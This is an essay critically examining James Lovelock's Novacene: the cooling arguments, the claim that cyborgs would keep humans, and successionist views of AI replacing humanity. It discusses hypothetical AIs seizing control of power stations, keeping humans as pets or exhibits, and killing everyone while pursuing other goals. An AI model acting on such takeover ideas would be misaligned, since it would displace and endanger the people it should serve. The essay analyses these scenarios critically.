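Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that in "several hundred million years" the Sun's heat would be more than we can take. In 1982 he had co-written the first estimate of this kind, which gave plants only another 100 million years before they starved. In a warmer climate, rain dissolves silicate rock faster, and this weathering takes carbon dioxide out of the air. That keeps the planet cool but eventually leaves too little carbon dioxide for photosynthesis.

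Recent estimates are much longer. Graham and colleagues give land plants 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, because newer data suggest that weathering responds less to temperature and that some plants need very little carbon dioxide. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, included weathering on the ocean floor and random changes in volcanic activity, and still found that more than a billion years was likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf get 1.35 to 1.87 billion. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) puts the end of oxygen-rich air about 1.08 billion years away, so animals may have less time than plants, though cyborgs would presumably not need to breathe.

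Haqq-Misra and Wolf use this formula for the Sun's brightness $t$ billion years from now, compared with today:

$$\frac{S}{S_0} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.38\,t/4.55}$$

By its estimate, the Sun will be 10% brighter in about 1.1 billion years. Lovelock expects the Novacene to last a century, and in that time the Sun brightens by less than one part in 100 million. So the brightening is no reason for cyborgs to act soon, especially since beings that think 10,000 times faster than people would experience a billion years as ten trillion.

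Lovelock's more urgent reason, the one he gave Mossman, is that an ageing Earth might not survive a shock. He thinks the planet could probably withstand 5 or even 10 degrees of warming on its own. But if an asteroid or a huge eruption also disabled the living things that remove carbon dioxide, the temperature might climb to 47 °C "comparatively quickly". A cooler Earth would have a larger margin of safety.

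Wanting a margin is sensible, but "comparatively quickly" is doubtful. Graham and colleagues use a figure of about 7.5 trillion moles for the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release each year. If nothing removed it, that would add one part per million every 24 years. Goldblatt and Watson cite a calculation that a very hot, wet climate like the one Popp and colleagues found requires more than 10,000 parts per million. At the volcanic rate, reaching that level would take over 200,000 years, and reaching even the 1,500 parts per million in Popp and colleagues' simulation would take about 25,000. The disaster itself, and the fires and decay after it, would add more carbon dioxide at the start, but hyperintelligent beings would still have a very long time to respond.

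### Why Lovelock changed his mind about heat

In 2014 Lovelock thought that heat would favour electronic life. According to The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock*, a review of that year's book, he expected a warmer world to produce life that could stand the heat, perhaps "based on silicon semiconductors". Later forms made of graphene or diamond could stand even more. Silicon leaves would turn sunlight into electricity, and electronic herbivores would feed on it. People could therefore "relax" about climate change. A few million survivors in air-conditioned cities would be enough to build the machines.

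*Novacene* does not withdraw the claim that electronics can stand more heat than people can. It argues for keeping the Earth cool because a hot ocean planet would keep getting hotter. If that were true, it would be a good answer to the 2014 view, because even heat-tolerant life would have no stable hot Earth to live on.

But a stable hot Earth may be possible. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulation with 20% more sunlight and today's carbon dioxide, the average temperature settles at 75 °C. The planet still has oceans, which would take about 3 billion years to escape into space. Every land plant would be dead, but the kind of electronic life Lovelock imagined in 2014 might be comfortable.

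The 2019 argument also doesn't cover smaller changes. An average temperature of 25 °C would be a catastrophe for people but make little difference to electronics. Cyborgs who accepted everything Lovelock says about water would have a reason to stay well below the point of no return, but not necessarily to keep a climate that suits humans. They might not want an ocean at all, because Lovelock's limit applies only to ocean planets, and a dry planet has no water vapour.

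If heat is the main danger, it is also odd that the cyborgs would stay on Earth. Lovelock's reason is that nowhere else in the Solar System would suit them better. That is true of people, who need air and liquid water, but cyborgs might prefer a colder planet or an orbit with constant sunlight. Lovelock admitted to BBC Science Focus that they might eventually find somewhere more comfortable. They would probably stay near Earth's mines and factories at first, but any that left would no longer need Earth to be cool.

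### Mirrors instead of plants

Lovelock compares a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which stays cooler because it evaporates water. He used this example with Appleyard to illustrate how organic life could maintain Gaia while silicon life alone could not. The example is not a good one, because the vapour releases the heat again when it condenses, so the tree mostly moves heat from its needles into the air. The planet as a whole cools only by reflecting more sunlight or sending more radiation to space.

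He has a better case in the carbon dioxide that living things remove. Plants make the soil more acidic and hold it in place, and Graham and colleagues report experiments in which this speeds up weathering by a factor of about 2 to 10. Their equation allows a rough estimate of what would happen without plants. Over long periods, weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes add. If plants speed it up by a factor $f$, then without them carbon dioxide must multiply by $r$, and the temperature must rise by $\Delta T$, until

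$$e^{\Delta T/31}\, r^{0.41} = f$$

The constants are those used by Zhu and colleagues. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 degrees, losing the plants would eventually warm it by about 5 degrees for $f = 2$ and 18 degrees for $f = 10$. So Lovelock is right that life cools the Earth a lot. But he exaggerates when he says that Earth would be like Venus without life, since rock weathers on a dead planet too. According to *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025), a runaway greenhouse probably could not happen at the Sun's present brightness, and weathering can prevent a massive build-up of carbon dioxide without any life.

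Could cyborgs cool the planet in some other way? Suppose the Sun is 10% brighter. Earth's effective temperature $T$ follows from the same balance of absorbed and emitted energy as Daisyworld's. It is now about 255 K, or −18 °C, and the greenhouse effect makes the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. Since $T$ grows with the fourth root of sunlight's strength, 10% more sunlight raises it to 255 × 1.1^(1/4), or about 261 K, a warming of 6 degrees before any feedbacks. Feedbacks increase the warming. Haqq-Misra and Wolf get 13 degrees for a Sun 9% brighter, and in Leconte and colleagues' model, Earth is close to a runaway greenhouse.

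To cancel all of this, the cyborgs would need to block about 9% of the sunlight, since 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. The planet would then receive the same light as before, so the feedbacks would never start. Mirrors could also make up for missing plants. By the same rough method as above, they would have to block about 4% to 12% of the sunlight to hold today's temperature.

Blocking 9% of sunlight would take at least 11 million square kilometres of mirror, more than the area of Canada. Goldblatt and Watson discuss a plan for a fleet of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun that would block 1.8%, a fifth as much. They worry that each shade would last only a few decades, so the fleet would need constant maintenance. They prefer moving Earth by repeatedly steering an asteroid past Jupiter and Earth to transfer orbital energy from Jupiter to Earth. Widening Earth's orbit by 5% would offset a 10%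 brighter Sun. Both projects are far beyond what people can do today, but Lovelock's cyborgs are supposed to be millions of times more intelligent than people, and they would have a billion years.

Lovelock has described two ways cyborgs could cool the Earth without organic life. He told BBC Science Focus that they might put up "reflective mirrors or something like that", and that such projects would be well within their capability. In *Novacene* he also imagines cooling the planet with "huge transmitters sited at the poles broadcasting junk mail" into space, as Chivers reports in UnHerd. To cancel a 10% brighter Sun, the transmitters would have to radiate about 600 times as much power as humanity now uses, so mirrors look like the better idea.

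Plants would still have some advantages over mirrors. They run without supervision, repair and replace themselves, and have been at work for hundreds of millions of years. Cyborgs might well keep them for a long time as a cooling system that takes little effort or resources, or as insurance in case the mirrors failed. But these are only practical reasons to keep plants, and Lovelock's argument requires the cyborgs to have no alternative.

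Chivers goes further and asks what would stop AIs as powerful as Lovelock suggests from clearing away the atmosphere, or turning the whole Earth into memory banks and processors. Lifting the atmosphere into space would take at least as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about 60 years, but that is not obviously too much for beings who could shade the planet. Chivers does not need to show that they would do it, because Lovelock claims that they will have to keep Earth much as it is, and he has not ruled out the alternatives.

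### Why keep humans?

Even if cyborgs needed organic life, they would not necessarily need people. Lovelock told Appleyard that humans would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do". He tried to explain those useful things in the interview with BBC Science Focus, saying that plants have to be there to turn sunlight into food and energy, and that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level".

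Human intelligence is a strange thing for the cyborgs to need, since they would have so much of their own. Lovelock himself compares the difference in speed between cyborgs and people to the one between people and plants, which suggests that cyborgs would have little use for human advice on keeping the Earth cool.

Crist, in the London Review of Books, doubts that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Life on Earth survived without people for more than 3 billion years. People have been warming the planet since they took up burning coal, so cyborgs who badly wanted it cool might see them as part of the problem. The cyborgs could respond without killing anyone, by taking control of the power stations. But wanting a cool Earth would give them no particular reason to leave humans in charge of anything,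 or to keep 8 billion of them.

Machines now depend on people to build and power them, and this is a stronger reason for peace than anything to do with the climate. But Lovelock's cyborgs are self-sufficient by definition, so this dependence would have ended by the time any existed.

### Whether Gaia would keep the peace

Mind Matters objects that Gaia can keep the peace only if she literally exists as a source of power. Lovelock may mean something more modest, that two sides who depend on each other will not fight. Godfrey-Smith, reviewing the 2014 book in the London Review of Books, describes acacia trees that grow hollows for ants to live in, while the ants bite and sting animals that try to eat the trees. The arrangement evolved through competition between trees, because those that housed ants reproduced more than those that did not. It lasts as long as both sides gain from it. A similar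 arrangement between humans and cyborgs would be in danger as soon as the cyborgs found an easier way to stay cool.

Godfrey-Smith denies that the planet as a whole works like the trees and the ants. Lovelock wrote that Gaia's goal is to keep the planet habitable, but he used "goal" for any state a system reliably reaches. In a more useful sense, a system has a goal if design or selection has shaped it to bring about some result, as natural selection has shaped the human body to hold a steady temperature. Nothing has shaped Earth in this way, because planets do not compete and reproduce. Some effects of living things do help life continue, but they are lucky by-products. So even if life has kept Earth cool for billions of years, that is no reason to expect a new problem, such as a second intelligent form of life, to turn out well too.

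Competition could even lead the cyborgs to act against their own interests. As Godfrey-Smith points out, a trait that helps its owners to reproduce can spread even if it would doom all life once it became common. Lovelock says Darwinian selection will govern the cyborgs too. Suppose one line of cyborgs multiplies faster by using more power. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which warms the planet for everyone, but only that line gets the extra descendants. The Earth might therefore get hotter even if every cyborg wanted it cool. Humans are already in a similar position, since they need a stable climate and have understood the danger for decades but still burn fossil fuels.

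Cyborgs might do better, because they could foresee the damage and perhaps agree on limits. But then peace would depend much more on what they wanted and which agreements they could enforce than on Gaia.

Lovelock does not promise that the peace will last. In the passage about humans and cyborgs needing each other, he writes that cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least". Later in the book, as Chivers reports, he writes that "organic Gaia will probably die" and that an electronic ecosystem will replace it. The cyborgs would then have a reason to protect people only until they had something better, and at 10,000 times human speed they could do 100,000 years' worth of thinking about it in ten years.

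## Lovelock's acceptance of human replacement and the replies to it

Lovelock expected electronic life to outlast humanity and did not think people should mind. "Do not be depressed by this," he writes in a passage that Appleyard quotes. "We have played our part." Some of his reasons for being calm are much better than others.

### Why he was calm

One reason for accepting replacement is that cyborgs would be family. In the extract in Nautilus, Lovelock calls people the parents of the cyborgs and says they are "already in the process of giving birth". Cyborgs would descend from human inventions, but parents usually hope to see something of themselves in their children and to matter to them, and Appleyard writes that the cyborgs "will rapidly become utterly different from us". Lovelock doubts that they would grieve for humans, since people do not mourn their own ancestor species. But nobody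 alive knew any *Homo erectus*, and our lack of grief does not show that dying out was fine for the last of them. Some ancestral species also disappeared only by gradually becoming new ones, so each generation still had children, while the last generation of humans would have none if machines replaced people.

When Prospect asked Lovelock whether humanity was doomed, he answered that "all species are doomed" because they are "obliged to evolve and change". He told Mossman that people "don't want to admit we are not the ultimate end-point". Humans surely will not last forever, but that is no reason to be calm about being replaced soon, just as the certainty of death is no reason to be calm about dying next week. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, while Appleyard has cyborgs ruling the world by the end of this century, so humanity could lose a very long future.

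Lovelock's best reason for accepting human replacement is that he valued understanding more than the species that has it, and he expected cyborgs to be better at it. He thought people should feel "proud as well as sad" about making way for them. In a passage Meehan Crist quotes in the London Review of Books, he ended his account of the Anthropocene with a "shout of joy" at how much people had learned.

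This is a good reason to prefer machine successors to no successors, but not to prefer them to humans who carry on living, unless better understanding is worth more than everything people would lose. Lovelock does not seem to have believed that consistently, since he told BBC Science Focus that life is "something to be enjoyed". If so, it matters whether cyborgs would enjoy anything, and what would happen to the people who could otherwise have enjoyed their lives.

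He also hoped that humans and the rest of organic life could have "a peaceful retirement during the first stage" of the change. The phrase comes from a question in the book about how people should plan their diplomacy to get such a retirement. Lovelock says that technical and scientific expertise cannot solve this problem, and then calls negotiations between the two species "almost impossible to imagine".

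It is also unclear how long the retirement would last. Appleyard gives the whole Novacene about a century, but Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that it could last a billion years or so. At some point, Powell explains, the cyborgs might replace green plants with solar-powered ones. Oxygen would then fall and the sky would turn brown. (People would starve long before they suffocated, because the air holds a huge store of oxygen.)

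### Humans as plants and pets

Lovelock expected cyborgs to see humans roughly as humans see plants, because cyborgs would think so much faster. He told BBC Science Focus that when somebody asked him how cyborgs could be interested in anything so slow, he thought, "Why do you go to Kew Gardens, then?", referring to London's botanic garden. He also writes that cyborg scientists "may well exhibit collections of live humans". He meant this kindly, calling plants "desirable things" and reminding Powell that people take their children to see an arboretum.

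Once the cyborgs are established, Lovelock writes, people will be no more in charge of them than a "much-loved pet is in charge of us", and it may be best to get used to the idea. In the extract on Peter Fisk's website, he suggests that cyborgs would entertain people endlessly, or that people could entertain them as flowers and pets delight us. He then notes that this is uncomfortably close to *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulated world and use them as a source of energy, and concedes that a "future as a battery is not an attractive option".

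These comparisons are less comforting than Lovelock intended. Kew's *State of the World's Plants and Fungi* (2020) estimated that two in five plant species were at risk of extinction, largely because people use the land for other things. People can love plants and still eat them, weed them and clear forests. A cyborg version of Kew might need only a few hundred humans. Pets also depend on their owners' wishes, and people decide which ones may breed. Unlike a plant, a person in an exhibition would probably mind being there, even if the cyborg visitors found that person slow.

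### What worried him

In his interviews from 2018 to 2020, Lovelock worried much more about the climate than about AI. In August 2018 he pointed to the wildfires in California and told the BBC's *Today* programme that humans may have "had our time". He still called himself an optimist because he expected AI-based life to take over, according to *Environmental expert James Lovelock says humans may have had their day* (Griffin, 2018). A year later he told BBC Science Focus that he was "a bit worried" about the planet's future. He said he had many grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and that the period in between could be "very dodgy".

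In June 2020 Lovelock warned that if people did nothing about climate change, "we will find ourselves removed from the planet". *A world redrawn* (Hood, 2020) reports that he thought the world had overreacted to Covid-19 and that he did not expect people to go back to emitting as much carbon dioxide as before. Emissions were at a record high again within two years. He doubted that people could switch to clean energy quickly enough, so he liked the idea of a sunshade in space to give them more time. The headline of an interview for his 101st birthday in July quotes him as saying that he and the biosphere were both "in the last 1%" of their lives. For a biosphere 3.7 billion years old, that would leave about 37 million years, far less than the several hundred million he had mentioned in 2019.

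Lovelock was also unsure that humanity's successors would be an improvement. People like to think that evolution will bring a change for the better, he told Prospect, "but who can be sure of this?" When Powell asked how he could be optimistic about a world after humans, he said that past the age of 100 an optimistic view "is the only one worth having", which is a good reason to be cheerful but doesn't show that things will go well.

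The use of AI in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, did alarm Lovelock. *Novacene* has a chapter called "Thinking Weapons", and according to The Economist he considered work on such weapons as foolish as it is deadly. Bio Based Press adds that he warned about leaders who want these weapons but mostly do not understand the technology.

Lovelock was a conscientious objector in the Second World War. He then caught anthrax while working at the National Institute for Medical Research, and learned that his work was connected to research into anthrax as a weapon. It is hard to say how far his views on weapons came from pacifism, since he told Appleyard that he "never did cease being a pacifist" but told Mossman that he had probably never had pacifist principles "except to please my mother".

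Lovelock's opposition to these weapons does not fit well with his confidence that Gaia will keep the peace. If cyborgs will be peaceful because they need a cool planet, it should not matter much in the long run whether their ancestors were weapons. It does matter if what people build now influences what cyborgs will want, but then it also matters what people build every other kind of AI to do.

### The reviews

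Admirers of *Novacene* liked its originality. Gribbin, who discloses that he is Lovelock's friend and biographer, writes in *When Computers Rule the World* that he would have ignored the book if it had been the ramblings of a once great mind, but he found it "as important and accessible as anything he has written". The Economist called it "mind-stretching stuff". Even Krzanowski, who thinks the argument may be "a bit too nebulous" to take seriously, recommends the book for its ideas.

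The book also offers relief from environmental guilt. Steven Poole called the book "a bracing corrective" in *The Guardian*. Lovelock writes that people have redeemed themselves for whatever harm they have done to the Earth "by acting simultaneously as parents and midwives to the cyborgs". But he also says that the Anthropocene was not a crime, in which case people have nothing to redeem. If the Anthropocene did cause harm, creating cyborgs helps the people who suffered it only if the cyborgs cool the planet in time.

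Russell Warfield, in Resurgence, found parts of the book "among the most paralysingly frightening" writing he had ever read, but also strangely comforting. He thinks it may not be so bad for humans to be one link in a chain, and asks whether this isn't better than outright extinction. It is better if those are the only two options. But Lovelock thinks organic life will probably die out in the end anyway, and Warfield leaves out other possibilities, such as people continuing to live with AI that works for them.

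Several critics disliked having to take so much on trust. Chivers calls the lack of references unforgivable in a science book. His example is Lovelock's remark that bumblebees "have been seen to play football". Chivers looked it up and concluded that the players were honey bees, a mistake that a footnote would have prevented. The experiment, which Olli Loukola and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017, used bumblebees, as Lovelock said.

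Krzanowski objects that Lovelock was not an expert on AI and that AlphaZero was "not even close to human intelligence". The second point was fair in 2021, but it is a weaker objection to Lovelock's forecast now that AI systems are much more general than AlphaZero.

Crist sees in the book "a mix of fatalism, techno-optimism and wishful thinking". She complains that Lovelock never considers whether people might stop using fossil fuels fast enough to save their civilisations. She is right about what he expected, but he still wanted people to try, and told Appleyard that they needed to replace fossil fuels "almost immediately". She also suggests, more kindly, that Lovelock believed humanity was doomed and was trying to find meaning in his life. Although this does not make the cyborgs any more likely, it may well explain why he found them comforting.

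### Chivers on the successors

One of Chivers's most serious objections is that it may be possible to build extremely powerful AIs that have no consciousness and no moral value of their own. Such machines could colonise the galaxy and answer every scientific question, but no conscious being would be there to care. "None of it would matter," he writes, borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the image comes from a discussion of how competition among digital minds might eliminate consciousness if it gave no competitive advantage. Lovelock's cyborgs would compete in this way, so the objection to his view is stronger than Chivers makes it.

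Lovelock does not have much of an answer to Chivers's worry that something could have enormous powers and no experiences. He writes as if a being that had understanding must also have consciousness, and vice versa, but a machine might predict the behaviour of every star without feeling anything. He does imagine a young cyborg hearing the crowd roar at a sports event and asks, "Does it react emotionally, just as humans do?", but he leaves the question open. When Powell asked whether cyborgs might exist only inside computers, Lovelock said that the significance of such life "would depend on what powers it had", which does not address this worry. Chivers does not show that cyborgs would lack consciousness, but he does not need to, because Lovelock's consolation works only if they have it, and as the astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell, nobody knows what consciousness is.

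Chivers also thinks Lovelock imagines AIs with human minds. They think faster than people but care about the same things, get bored and impatient, and remain separate individuals rather than parts of a hive mind. But Höller (2021), in *Gaia, Cyborgs, and the Novacene*, quotes Lovelock's warning against thinking of electronic life as "humanoid in any way". Lovelock pictured the cyborgs as spheres that communicate by telepathy, which is at least partway to a hive mind, and he expected a whole ecosystem of them, from microbes upwards.

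But this is mostly about the cyborgs' bodies and how they communicate, while Chivers is asking what they would care about. Lovelock does give them human tastes, since he has them finding a flight to Australia boring, putting on exhibitions and enjoying people as people enjoy flowers. He also told Powell that a human trying to understand the cyborgs' world would be like "a dog trying to understand a genius". If that is right, he cannot know what they would enjoy.

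Finally, Chivers objects to treating the future as inevitable. He says that whether AI turns out well or badly depends on how people build it and what they tell it to do. Anyone who assumes that the outcome is settled, for better or worse, gives up responsibility for it. Lovelock is inconsistent about this. He writes that the evolution of cyborgs "may soon pass from our hands" and that they will be "entirely free of human commands", because they will have evolved from code they wrote themselves. But he also writes that "the fate of the knowing cosmos hangs upon our response", and his opposition to autonomous weapons would be pointless if human choices made no difference. So he leaves room for choice but gives very little advice on how to use it.

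Chivers is also too confident when he says that AIs will be computers that do what we tell them. Engineers train today's AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the systems do not always follow instructions. This makes a good outcome harder to get, but people still decide whether to build such systems and what to use them for.

### Other views of replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machine successors before Lovelock did. His *Mind Children* (1988) set out a version of what is now called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The book also treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999) he writes that people should give these children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected taxes on robot-run companies to pay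 for a comfortable retirement for humanity. Unlike Lovelock in *Novacene*, he also thought that people could join the machines by transferring their minds into them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error learning that AlphaZero used, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no unified authority that could decide against it, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

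This is a better argument than Lovelock's appeal to evolution, because readers can examine each step. The first step is open to doubt, since countries sometimes agree to give up a technology. They agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after Lovelock's measurements helped reveal the problem. AI would be harder to give up, though, because people expect much more money and power from it than they did from refrigerants.

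Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, accepts that humans will not lead forever, but not that every successor would be acceptable. In *A Worthy Successor* (2023) he argues that the aim should be an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities. His view therefore takes account of Chivers's worry about consciousness and gives people a reason to be careful about what they build.

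Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A machine could therefore be highly intelligent without valuing knowledge, gardens or people. Nearly any goal would also give it reasons to acquire resources, including the ones people need to live.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that developers using anything like current methods cannot control what a superintelligence will want, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. They do not expect it to keep humans as pets, because it could make something that suited it better, much as people turned wolves into dogs. They also warn that if a superintelligence built as many power plants and computers as it could, the waste heat might make Earth too hot for people, whereas Lovelock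 expects cyborgs to protect people by keeping Earth cool.

| | Is replacement inevitable? | Would it be good? | What happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock | Mostly, as part of evolution | Yes, because understanding continues | Cyborgs keep them at first, but they probably die out |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes, because the machines are our children | They retire comfortably or move into machines |
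| Sutton | Yes | It can be, and people should prepare for it | Uncertain, though some may enhance themselves |
| Faggella | In the long run | Only if the successor is worthy | No guarantee of survival |
| Bostrom | No | Not by default | They may die out if the AI has the wrong goals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, if countries ban superintelligence | No | Everyone dies |

Some people who fear replacement would accept a future that did not belong to humans. In his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares writes that he would count a future full of strange artificial minds as a win if they were having their own kind of fun. He expects AIs to make the future bleak, because he sees no reason they would care about fun, wonder or joy unless people worked out how to make them care. In *Novacene*, Lovelock assumes that cyborgs will want to understand the cosmos and does not consider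 what would happen if they wanted something else.
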